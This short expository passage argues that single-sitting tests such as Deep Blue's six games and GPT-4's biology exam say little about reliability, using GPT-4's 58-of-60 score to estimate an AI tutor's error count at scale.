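Neither of the older milestones tested reliability very well. Deep Blue's victory took only six games, and OpenAI based GPT-4's published biology result on a single run through each half of the exam. One sitting is usually enough to assess a student, since someone who can explain cell division one week can normally still do it the next. A single sitting is less informative about a system that answers the same questions for thousands of people. GPT-4 got 58 of its 60 multiple-choice questions right, an excellent score, but an AI tutor with the same error rate that answered 10,000 such questions a day would get more than 300 wrong.
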